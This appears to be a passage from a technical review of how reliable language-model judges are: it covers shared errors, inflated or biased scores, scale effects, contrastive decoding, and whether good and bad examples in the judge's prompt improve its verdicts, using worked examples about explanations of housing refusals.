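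Rao and Callison-Burch found the same problem in models from different companies. They compared the decision model Jev with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the items where Jev was most confident but wrong, 96% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its mistake. Independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. Using each company's more expensive model didn't solve the problem.

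The judges also agreed with each other more than with people on all seven data sets that used rating scales. On one set of chatbot answers, for example, average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people, measured with a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. Some of this gap could come from inconsistent human ratings, or from the judges all being stricter than people. Either way, agreement among all the judges is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

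Panels may still be worth using where their members' errors differ, as in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results on sentiment and toxicity. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose a different panel for each text. They trained a program to use features such as the text's length, readability and topic to predict which of ten judges would agree with human experts. The program then averaged the scores of the most promising judges, weighting each score by the judge's predicted reliability. On summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, these panels matched human rankings better than single judges or fixed panels did. But developers can't use this method unless they have texts that experts have already scored.

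## Why do judges give scores that are too high?

Scores can be too high in three ways. A judge may add about the same amount to every score, which is a constant shift. It may give nearly every text a score close to the top of the scale, so that the scores bunch together. Or it may score most texts correctly but miss the flaws in some bad ones. Here are five invented explanations, marked from 1 to 10 with a pass mark of 6:

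| Explanation | People | Judge with a constant shift | Judge with bunched scores | Judge that misses a flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 8.6 | 6 |
| Number passed | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Spearman correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The constant shift distorts only the pass rate. The judge still ranks the explanations in the same order as human raters do, and raising its pass mark from 6 to 8 would make its verdicts match people's.

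Bunching damages both the pass rate and the ranking. A pass mark of 9 would remove A and B, but no pass mark can separate C from D, because the judge gives them the same score. Decimal scores, such as G-Eval's weighted averages, might still separate them.

The average score rises least for the judge that misses a flaw, but that judge ranks the explanations worst because it gives B the same score as the best one. Any pass mark high enough to reject B would also reject every other explanation.

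### Judges that shift every score

Large shifts from human marks are common, but they are often downward. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models marked 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, yet their correlations with the human marks were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53. Updating a judge can also change its shift. Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did.

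Eleven of the twelve judges were harsher than people. The human marks came from online practice sites, which may be generous, but the judges were also harsher than trained raters on four sets of English essays. On two of those sets, the judges were relatively lenient on weak essays and harsh on strong ones, which can't be corrected by changing every score by the same amount.

In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges gave higher scores than human experts, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, gave slightly lower ones. Grok 4.3 averaged only 2 percentage points above the experts, the smallest gap among the four lenient judges, because its scores that were too high and too low largely cancelled out. Its individual scores were off by 13 points on average, more than any other judge's.

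Stronger models may be stricter judges. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 models marked each other's answers, and the models whose own answers got higher marks tended to give lower marks to others (correlation of −0.685). The stronger models may have noticed more flaws, but the study doesn't show that the stricter judges were more accurate.

### Judges that accept bad explanations

The best evidence on missed flaws comes from a task close to explaining program failures. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, explaining what was wrong and how to fix it. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. The judges received the assignment, the student's code, the test results and the corrected code from the model that wrote the feedback, but no correct feedback to compare with.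 People labelled the feedback from six of the models.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (sensitivity) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (specificity). Some of the feedback they accepted suggested wrong fixes or mentioned code that wasn't in the student's program.

Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could miss most of it and still agree with people nearly all the time. For a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback, the agreement is:

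0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 ≈ 0.91

As with the failure explanations, a program that accepted all the feedback would agree with people slightly more often than the judge does, at 92.5%. If half the feedback were invalid, the judge would agree with people only 60.5% of the time.

Raw agreement can even favour the wrong judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, far more than most judges did, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. If 7.5% of the feedback were invalid, it would agree with people about 82% of the time, less often than the judge above. But a developer who mainly wants to keep bad explanations from users, as the Netflix team does, would probably be better off with Gemini.

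A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and more than a quarter of it got past every judge. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a *minority veto*, which rejects feedback if at least four judges call it invalid. They used each method to estimate the share of a writer's feedback that was valid. After they repaired badly formatted verdicts, the largest error was 4.8 percentage points for the majority vote and 2.8 for the veto.

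The veto estimates the pass rate well but is a poor filter. It accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback but rejected only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, it would reject about 42 valid pieces and accept about 52 invalid ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so the estimated pass rate is only about one point too high.

The second remedy was a regression that uses human labels to estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity, then finds the share of valid feedback that best explains all the judges' pass rates. With labels for five writers, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. Comparing this with the veto's 2.8 points may favor the regression, because 2.8 is the veto's largest error over six writers and 1.2 is an average. With no labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points, so it needs some human labels. Like other corrections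 to pass rates, it doesn't identify which pieces of feedback are bad.

Jain and colleagues measured how often judges accept bad feedback, but not why. One likely reason is that a judge without a reference overlooks mistakes it would make itself. That can't be the whole explanation, because some judges also accept obviously wrong answers. In *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, Šindelář and Bojar (2025) report on judges that scored answers from 0 to 100, given the source text and the question. Gemma-3-27B gave ordinary answers an average of 83. When the questions and answers didn't match, or the questions were garbled, its average fell only to between 59 and 67. The smaller Mistral-7B's average fell from 62 to 58 or 59.

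Gemma's marks for these altered pairs had a standard deviation of at least 40 points, so it must have given some very low marks and others close to 100. It recognised many of the bad pairs and missed many others. A constant shift in its marks would not produce this pattern. A few of the high marks were deserved, because the answer correctly said that the source didn't cover the question. Šindelář and Bojar doubt that this explains why the drop was so small.

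### Scores that depend on the numbers on the scale

Scores can bunch together when a model is more likely to output the token "4" than "3", whatever text it is judging. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) proposes prompting the judge to generate random numbers to find out which ones it tends to produce, then correcting its scores for that bias.

A related problem is *score-range bias*, in which results depend on the range of the scale, such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items on three scales. Agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores and, unlike Spearman correlation, falls if one group scores consistently higher. The correlation was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840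 on 0 to 100. These differences are small, and the 0 to 10 scale did best on MT-Bench, so these results don't establish that one scale is best for explanations.

*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) isolates the effect of the numbers used on a rating scale by keeping five points and changing only the starting number. Small models rated the coherence of news summaries on scales of 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. For Qwen2.5-14B, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.468 on the 1 to 5 scale but 0.313 on the 2 to 6 scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was highest on the 3 to 7 scale, at 0.426, and lowest on the 2 to 6 scale, at 0.257.

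A preference for certain numbers inflates scores only if those numbers are near the top of the scale, and the favoured numbers were not always high. On the 2 to 6 scale, the Llama models mostly gave a 4, the middle score, while the smaller Qwen models often gave a 2, the lowest. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) also cites several studies in which judges avoided both ends of the scale.

Reversing the scale is a way to check whether a high score reflects the quality of the explanation or a bias towards a particular number. Suppose a judge gives an explanation a 4 on a scale where 5 is excellent. If the prompt is changed so that 1 is excellent, a judge that follows the descriptions should give a 2, which converts to a 4 on the original scale. A judge biased towards the number 4 will give another 4, which converts to a 2. Averaging the original and converted scores gives 4 for the first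 judge and 3 for the second. If the explanation deserves a 3, averaging removes all of the second judge's error, but if it deserves a 2, averaging removes only half.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this test on seven judges and five data sets in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*. They also repeated the original prompt to allow for random variation. On news summaries, GPT-4o-mini gave the same score 90% of the time when they repeated the prompt but only 65% of the time when they reversed the scale. For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. In 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and data set, agreement was more than 2 percentage points lower with the reversed scale than with the repeated prompt. Averaging the scores from the two directions brought them closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, though usually slightly.

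### Correcting scores with a second model

Fujinuma's own remedy is *contrastive decoding*, which uses a smaller model from the same family to estimate the judge's preference for certain numbers. Related models tend to favour the same ones, and the smaller model is also worse at judging, so its probabilities reflect the preference more than the quality of the text. The correction has four steps:

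1. Both models receive the same prompt, with the article, the summary and the scale.
2. A program reads the probability that each model gives to each possible score.
3. It adjusts how sharply the smaller model's probabilities differ, using a setting called temperature.
4. For each score s, it calculates log p(s) − λ log q(s), and the score with the highest result becomes the verdict.

Here p is the judge's probability, q is the smaller model's adjusted probability and λ sets the strength of the correction. In this invented example, λ is 0.5:

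| Score | Judge's probability | Smaller model's probability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.44 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | −1.09 |

The judge alone would give a 4. The smaller model puts even more weight on 4, so the correction reduces the weight on 4 and the final score becomes 3.

Contrastive decoding compares two models' output probabilities and needs no good or bad examples in the prompt, so it is unrelated to contrastive examples despite the similar name.

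For Qwen2.5-14B, the correction raised the average Spearman correlation over the four scales from 0.392 to 0.438, a relative gain of 11.7%. The first version of Fujinuma's paper reported a gain of up to 11.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the less common scales. The correlation rose from 0.313 to 0.426 on the 2 to 6 scale but only from 0.468 to 0.470 on the 1 to 5 scale, so a developer who already uses 1 to 5 with this judge would gain almost nothing.

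The results also depend on the second model. On the 1 to 5 scale, Llama-3.1-8B's correlation rose from 0.309 to 0.390 with a 1B model but only to 0.315 with a 3B model. When Fujinuma corrected Qwen2.5-14B with a 7B model instead of a 3B one, its correlation on that scale fell to 0.282, probably because the 7B model was good enough to give high probabilities to correct scores, which the correction then penalised. A developer also needs some texts with human scores to choose λ and the temperature, and access to both models' probabilities.

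### Length and polish

Judges may also reward features that make an explanation look good, such as length, fluent wording and formatting. This raises all the scores by a similar amount if the explanations are equally long and polished, but it also changes the ranking if some are longer or more polished than others.

The evidence on length is mixed. The 2026 paper *Judging the Judges*, which also found the preference for markdown, compared answers with padded versions of them. Three of the five judges preferred the padded versions, Claude preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five usually chose the longer one. The difference between padding and added content matters for explanations, because a longer account of the housing refusal may be better if it adds the second reason and worse if it only repeats the first.

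*Reliability without Validity* measured judges' preference for longer answers on MT-Bench and found almost none in any of the 21 judges it tested. It used one prompt and one measure of this preference, and it warns against assuming the problem has disappeared elsewhere.

Some newer models favour short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which are trained to score answers directly instead of following a judging prompt. On school mathematics, an older model based on DeBERTa picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. A newer Llama-based model picked it 56.2% of the time when it was verbose and 81.2% when it was concise. Telling every judge to penalise length could therefore make some of them worse.

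Polished writing can raise scores on criteria unrelated to style. Teachers call this the *halo effect*, in which a good overall impression of an essay lifts all its marks. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation that remained between a judge's marks for different criteria after accounting for the essay's quality. Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt roughly halved this correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate prompts might also stop an explanation's fluent wording from raising its mark for accuracy, although nobody tested that here. People show the halo effect too, and Sunkavalli found no good evidence that language models show it more strongly.

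### A judge that was stricter than an expert

In a study of air traffic control, the judge gave lower scores than a human expert, not higher ones. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models play the controller for a recorded flight around San Francisco Bay. GPT-5.5 marked the replies from 1 to 5, and a human expert also marked 180 of them. The expert's overall marks averaged 3.91 and the judge's averaged 3.12.

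Good style did not lead this judge to give high scores for content. Across all the replies it marked, its scores averaged about 4.1 for using aircraft callsigns correctly and 4.1 for being concise, but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. Scoring style and content separately may have helped, but the judge also saw the real controller's reply. This reference made the content easier to check, but it may also have led the judge to mark down valid alternatives.

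The human expert could see the judge's scores while marking. This probably pulled the expert's marks towards the judge's, so the real gap could be larger than 0.79. With only one expert, it is also impossible to tell whether the judge was too strict or the expert too generous.

The gap was 0.40 points for replies the judge rated 4 or 5 and 1.44 points for those it rated 1 or 2. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that the judge is especially harsh on bad replies. But sorting replies by the judge's own marks exaggerates this pattern, since the lowest group will include replies the judge underrated by mistake. Sorting them by a second expert's marks would give a fairer test.

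## Do good and bad examples in the prompt make a judge more reliable?

A developer whose judge is too generous can put marked examples in its prompt. *Contrastive examples* include both good and bad cases, so that the judge sees the difference. Here is a simpler version of the earlier housing prompt, with one good and one bad example added:

> Two rules apply to public housing. A family's net assets must not exceed $100,000, and the family must not own a home it could live in. Mark the last explanation below for completeness from 1 to 5. A 5 means that it names all the rules that barred the family, a 3 means some of them, and a 1 means none.
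>
> The first two explanations are examples. They went to a family with net assets of $140,000 and a flat fit to live in.
>
> "We refused your application because your net assets are above the $100,000 limit and because you own a flat you could live in." Score: 5
>
> "We have carefully considered your circumstances and the rules for public housing, and we regret that we cannot approve your application." Score: 1
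>
> The last explanation went to a family with net assets of $130,000 and a house fit to live in.
>
> "We refused your application because your net family assets exceed the permitted limit of $100,000." Score:

The bad example is about as long as the good one and at least as polite, so the main difference is whether they name the rules. If the good one were much longer, the judge might favour long explanations. The last explanation still deserves a 3, but neither example shows what a 3 looks like, so the judge still has to apply the written scale.

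### Two effects that examples could have

Examples could help by clarifying what the scores mean. A word such as "complete" is ambiguous, and a judge may give a 4 to an explanation that merely sounds thorough. The bad example shows that a considerate letter without reasons gets a 1. If the judge applies the same standard to the next explanation, its scores should move closer to those of whoever marked the examples.

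Examples could also change the judge's *prior*, meaning how likely it is to give each verdict before considering the explanation. Language models tend to continue patterns, so after three examples marked "accept" and one marked "reject", the judge becomes more likely to output "accept" regardless of the explanation.

Suppose a judge without examples has a 40% chance of accepting a borderline explanation and a 5% chance of accepting a clearly bad one. The odds of acceptance are 0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.67 and 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.05. If adding examples triples both odds, the probabilities rise to 67% and 14%. If the judge always gives the more likely verdict, it now accepts the borderline explanation and still rejects the clearly bad one. The examples have made the judge more lenient but no better at telling good explanations from bad ones.

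Examples that clarify the judge's scale should improve sensitivity or specificity without doing much harm to the other, whereas examples that change its prior normally improve one at the expense of the other. A study that reports only how many texts the judge accepts therefore can't show which effect its examples had.

### A good example, a bad example or both

Lail and Markham (2026), of the company Composo AI, compared these options directly in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They used 1,753 items from RewardBench 2, each with a question and four chatbot answers, one of which is the best. The questions cover factual accuracy, relevance, mathematics, precise instructions and safety. GPT-5.4 scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, with reasoning switched off. Its judgment counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than the other three, so a tie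 for first place was an error.

For each question, Lail and Markham picked another question at random from the same category and put it in the prompt with an answer and a score. The good example was the best answer to that other question, and the bad example was one of the inferior answers. As a control, they also took examples from a different category. These are the shares of correct judgments:

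| Example in the prompt | One score per answer | Average of eight scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| One good | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| One bad | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good and one bad | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| One from a different category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

The contrastive prompt, with one good and one bad example, did 1 point worse than the prompt with only a bad example. This gap is too small to support Lail and Markham's suggestion that distinguishing an answer from a known bad one may be easier for a judge than matching it to a good one. The 95% confidence interval was ±2.1 points for single scores without an example and ±1.8 points for averages of eight. Lail and Markham give no overall intervals for single scores with examples, but those would be about as wide.

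Comparing the prompts question by question could detect smaller differences, because they were all tested on nearly the same questions. Lail and Markham report such a comparison for other techniques but not for the examples. All four kinds of example did better than none on single scores, but they were all compared with the same baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, every kind of example would have looked helpful.

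Even the small gain disappeared when the judge scored each answer eight times and the scores were averaged. Lail and Markham's explanation is that an example makes the judge's scores less noisy, and averaging has already removed most of the noise. Consistent with this, an example from another category helped as much as a good example from the same one, which suggests that the judge learned little about what makes a good answer to a particular kind of question.

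The judge had little chance to learn a human standard from the examples, because GPT-5.4 had scored them itself. If it overrated a bad answer, that answer went into the prompt with a high score. Examples scored by people might have a larger effect.

The test also measures only whether the judge can pick the best of four answers. An example that lowered every score by the same amount would not change the accuracy, though a lenient judge of explanations may need that correction. The results are therefore poor evidence about whether examples help a judge decide which explanations to accept.

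### Written criteria and averaging did more

Lail and Markham also tried adding a one-sentence criterion for each category. For mathematics, they told the judge to check whether the reasoning is valid, the steps are correct and the final answer is accurate. They wrote these criteria themselves before collecting any data, and did not derive them from pairs of good and bad answers.

The criteria raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% with single scores and from 81.5% to 83.6% with averages of eight. Without the criteria, averaging eight scores raised accuracy by 9.8 points, and averaging three gave about 70% of that gain. Eight scores cost about five times as much as one, while adding the criteria cost almost nothing.

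Much of the benefit came from breaking ties. If the reported tie rates cover every question without a single winner, the results break down as follows:

| Method | Best answer won | Tie | Another answer won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One score | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| One score with a criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| Eight scores | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Eight scores with a criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% |

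The criterion turned some ties into correct choices without adding wrong ones. Averaging resolved many more ties, but it raised the share of clearly wrong choices from 7.9% to 14.0%. Averaging is still worthwhile for a developer who must pick one answer every time. It is less useful to a developer who can send ties to a person, because it hides some cases the judge could not decide.

Averaging eight scores raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% even with greedy decoding, which should make the model pick the most likely token every time. Lail and Markham attribute the gain to small rounding differences in the hardware, which make a hosted model's output vary from call to call.

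A criterion can also help one judge and harm another. With single scores, the sentence about mathematics raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics questions from 61.2% to 73.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 75.3% to 68.1%. With eight scores, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 75.3%. A drop of nearly 14 points is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 183 questions.

Adding a bad example to the criterion did not improve accuracy further. With eight scores, GPT-5.4 was 82.6% accurate when given both and 83.6% accurate when given only the criterion. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini was 79.2% accurate with both and 81.5% accurate with only the criterion.

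These results come from judges that scored short chatbot answers without reasoning internally first. Reasoning might also make scores steadier, in which case averaging them would help less.

### What if most of the examples are accepted?

The clearest evidence that examples can make a judge worse comes from a study of *label balance*, the share of accepted and rejected cases among the examples. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, accept or reject a model's answers to questions about short videos. The judge saw the correct answer but not the video, so it was not reference-free.

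The researchers kept the answers the same and changed only the four examples in the prompt. They compared the verdicts with human labels for 200 answers from each of two data sets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two people labelled every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 decided the cases on which they disagreed. The labels accepted 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers. The researchers' error counts also give the judge's specificity:

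| Accepted examples | NExT-QA answers accepted | Specificity | MSVD-QA answers accepted | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 62% | 64.0% | 58% |
| 2 of 4 (first set) | 55.5% | 54% | 61.5% | 52% |
| 2 of 4 (second set) | 55.0% | 62% | 66.0% | 56% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 24% | 83.0% | 29% |

With three accepted examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. With the other sets, it stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate. This mostly accepted set raised sensitivity compared with the mostly rejected set, for instance from 73% to 94% on NExT-QA. But specificity fell by 38 points, as we would expect if the examples shifted the judge's prior.

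Balancing the examples prevented the inflated acceptance rate, but the judge's individual verdicts were still unreliable. Its overall acceptance rate was close to people's because its false acceptances and false rejections cancelled out, and its kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.17 to 0.36 across all the sets.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that mostly rejected examples didn't make the judge too strict because it already leans towards acceptance. On their account, accepted examples strengthen that lean, while rejected ones first have to cancel it. They did not record the probabilities that would test this. Their figures also give it little support, since with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases.

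A more basic weakness is that there was only one set of mostly accepted examples and only one of mostly rejected ones. The mostly accepted set also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues argue that question type matters too little to cause such a large jump, which is plausible, but something else about those four examples could have contributed. A second mostly accepted set with the usual mix would have been a better test.

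There is some evidence from prompts with a single example. On the full test sets, the judge's acceptance rate was 5.1 points higher for NExT-QA answers and 7.4 points higher for MSVD-QA answers when the example was an accepted one. But the model that wrote the answers saw the same example, so the answers may have changed too.

The judge's acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% depending on which of five single examples was in the prompt. A researcher who had tried only the first example would have reported a rise of 16 points over the prompt without examples. The average rise across the five was 5.9 points, which could be due to chance. Any study that tests only one set of examples could be similarly misleading.

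Developers can easily end up with mostly accepted examples in a prompt. They like to show a judge good work, and random sampling also yields mostly good examples when bad explanations are rare. In Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Four examples drawn at random from such a collection would include at least three valid ones 97% of the time, so a developer who wants a balanced set has to search for bad examples deliberately.

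It is unclear how strongly label balance affects a reference-free judge of explanations. When the judge has no correct answer to compare with, more verdicts may be borderline, which would give the prior more influence. But many current judges are much more capable than Llama-3.1-8B and may be less easily swayed. Scores from 1 to 5 might also behave differently from yes-or-no verdicts.

### Cases in which examples helped

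The largest reported improvement comes from a study of role-play. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) studied a training exercise in which a user negotiates a software contract with a simulated supplier. Each of the supplier's 23 turns had one reply written by a human and one by a language model. Thirty-eight people each rated the replies for about half the conversation, and then Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the replies with and without rated examples in its prompt.

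These are the correlations with human ratings of overall quality, using examples from random points in the conversation. They are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

| Replies | No examples | Three examples | Six examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a model | −0.001 | 0.281 | 0.659 |
| Written by a person | 0.632 | 0.562 | 0.516 |
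| All | 0.519 | 0.549 | 0.659 |

The large rise in correlation, from −0.001 to 0.659, applies only to replies written by a model. Over all replies, the gain was 0.14. The correlation for replies written by people fell, though with 23 replies a change of that size could easily be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the rise in model-written replies.

The gain also depended on which examples the judge saw. When the six examples came from the start of the conversation instead of random points, the correlation for model-written replies was only 0.358. On other criteria, six random examples raised the correlation over all replies from 0.298 to 0.482 for how interesting the replies were, but lowered it from 0.478 to 0.211 for how well the replies used the background information.

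All the example replies came from the conversation the judge was rating, and Lu and colleagues don't say whether they excluded those replies when they calculated the correlations. If they didn't, the judge had already seen the human ratings for some of the replies, which would inflate the correlations. Lu and colleagues chose the examples by position or at random, without trying to include both good and bad ones, so the study doesn't show what contrast adds.

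An older study, *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024), gave GPT-3.5 a contrastive pair of essays, one with a low human mark and one with a high mark. The correlation between the model's marks and those of the first of two human raters rose from 0.36 to 0.65 on 100 essays about computers and from 0.28 to 0.50 on 200 essays about patience.

GPT-3.5 used the scale very differently from people, which left room for examples to help. On the full set of essays about computers, marked from 1 to 6, its average mark was 1.90, while the raters' averages were about 4.3. The examples showed it what kind of essay gets a high mark. The better correlation suggests that they improved how it ordered the essays, but doesn't show whether its marks became less harsh.

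Llama-2-70B, the other judge, received only one example because longer prompts made it fail. Its correlation with the first rater fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on the computer essays and rose from 0.49 to 0.52 on the others. This may mean that examples help most when a judge initially agrees poorly with human raters. It could also mean that two contrasting examples work better than one, but Kundu and Barbosa did not test GPT-3.5 with a single example. Both models are also much weaker than current judges.

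### Cases in which examples did not help

A study of creative writing came closer to testing the effect of contrast. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026, *CLIN*) had models rate 200 short Persian literary texts on six qualities, including originality and emotion. Five people had rated the same texts from 1 to 3. The researchers tried prompts with the examples that had the highest human scores, the lowest, and a mixture of high, medium and low.

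The mixture worked best of the three, but no better than using no examples. In pilot tests with several models, examples generally lowered the correlation with human ratings. GPT-4.1 did best with examples, but even its scores were largely unchanged and sometimes agreed less well with human ratings. With the mixture, its Spearman correlation ranged from 0.50 for elaboration (how richly a text develops its ideas) to 0.18 for attractiveness.

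These examples had human scores, so the study avoids a weakness of Lail and Markham's experiment. But creative quality is partly a matter of taste, and a few examples may not convey how five raters feel about metaphors. Completeness is easier to demonstrate, and the examples in the housing prompt show a simple rule that a judge can apply to any refusal.

Examples can also seem to work until the judge is used on new texts. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers built a judge of short stories from 97 stories that people had rated. They set aside a fifth as possible examples and chose a varied selection for the prompt. On the remaining stories, the best single judge, Llama 3.1 70B with seven examples, reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.606 with the human ratings. Using the best judge for each quality raised this to 0.644. An earlier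 method without examples had reached about 0.51, but it used GPT-4o, so the examples may not account for the improvement.

The researchers then used the combined judge on 60 new pairs of stories, each with one story from a reasoning model, such as GPT-5, and one from a model without reasoning training. The judge scored the reasoning model's story higher in 98.3% of the pairs, while people gave it 55.2% of their votes. For DeepSeek's models, the judge chose the reasoning model's story 95% of the time, and people chose it 42.9%.

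People barely agreed about these stories (alpha = 0.070), so no judge could have matched them closely. But this judge favored the same side in 59 of 60 pairs, which clearly doesn't reproduce their divided opinions. Its average preference was small, 0.41 points on a 1-to-5 scale, but consistent enough to decide almost every pair. The examples came from older stories that differed more in quality, and they evidently didn't prepare the judge for closer comparisons.

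The story study compared prompts with five, seven and ten examples, and the best single judge used seven. It leaves open whether *many-shot* prompts, which contain dozens or hundreds of marked examples, would work better. They would cover more of the rating scale, but they would cost more to run and still need a sensible balance of labels.

### Judges can resist what the prompt tells them

Examples can teach a judge a new standard only if the prompt can move the judge away from its usual one. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 judges that decided whether requests to a chatbot were safe. The prompts contained definitions and background information rather than labelled examples, so the evidence is indirect.

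In one experiment, the researchers changed the definition of safety given to the judges. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a neutral one. Following these definitions would have required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts on a set of requests in four languages, but they changed only about 5% on average. With the standard definition, they did about as well as with no definition, which suggests they mostly relied on what they had learned in training.

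The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts when the prompt kept the same rules but didn't mention safety, asking for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". Apparently, they could follow the new rules but had trouble applying them to a word with a familiar meaning.

Background information helped when the judges lacked it. On 194 requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the average F1 score by 0.06. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests that a judge detects with the share of its warnings that are correct. Explaining regional terms did not consistently help on the requests in four languages, probably because most of the judges already had this information.

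A judge's standard for a "good" explanation may be similarly fixed, in which case a few examples may not stop it from rewarding fluent but incomplete explanations. Asking it whether the text names every rule that barred the family might work better, since the answer depends less on the judge's standard for quality. Nobody has compared these two methods on explanations.

Ahmad and colleagues found that four examples can change many verdicts. A judge that resists new definitions could still respond this way if it copied the examples' pass rate without adopting the standard behind them. That would be the worst outcome for a developer, because the scores would change but the judgment would not improve. The two studies used different judges and tasks, so this is only a possible way to reconcile their results.

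### The missing test on explanations

Only one study in this section is about explanations. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) examined passages meant to explain why a model predicted a violation of human rights, using ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights. One legal expert and two computer methods each picked out passages from every case, which produced 30 documents. A second expert decided whether the passages supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to reach it. The researchers then compared three language models with this expert.

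Thirty documents are too few to measure how much examples improve a judge's reliability. If a judge agreed with the expert on 70% of them, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 16 points. An improvement to 80% would mean agreement on just three more documents. Using some of the documents as examples would leave even fewer for the test. With only one expert's verdicts, it is also impossible to measure how much other lawyers would disagree.

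None of these studies tests the effect of contrastive examples alone on a judge of explanations and checks the result against human labels, and there may be no such study yet. Lail and Markham varied the kind of example but used chatbot answers and the judge's own scores. Modarres and colleagues used human scores but studied creative writing. Ahmad and colleagues studied label balance with a judge that had the correct answers.

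A direct test would use explanations that people had already marked, including plenty of bad ones. The judge would score them using each of four prompts, which would contain no examples, two good examples, two bad examples, or one of each. Keeping the number of examples the same in the last three prompts would separate the effect of contrast from the effect of having more examples. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with several sets of examples, because a single choice changed the results so much on NExT-QA.

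Such a test should report sensitivity and specificity separately, to show whether the judge had become more accurate or only stricter. The margin of error for the share of bad explanations that the judge rejects would be about 7 percentage points with 200 bad explanations, and about 25 with 15, which would be half of the legal documents. A fifth prompt with a one-sentence criterion and no examples would show whether the examples were worth finding and marking.

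## Is it better to turn contrasting examples into written criteria?

In Lail and Markham's experiment, a one-sentence criterion helped a judge more than a good and a bad example did, but the researchers had written that criterion from their own knowledge. A developer can also get criteria from examples by having a model compare a good text with a bad one and describe how they differ. The judge then marks new texts by that description. A written criterion takes up less of the prompt than the examples do, and a person can read and correct it.

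### From a pair of explanations to a criterion

Here are two invented explanations for the family with net assets of $130,000 and a house fit to live in. The first is better:

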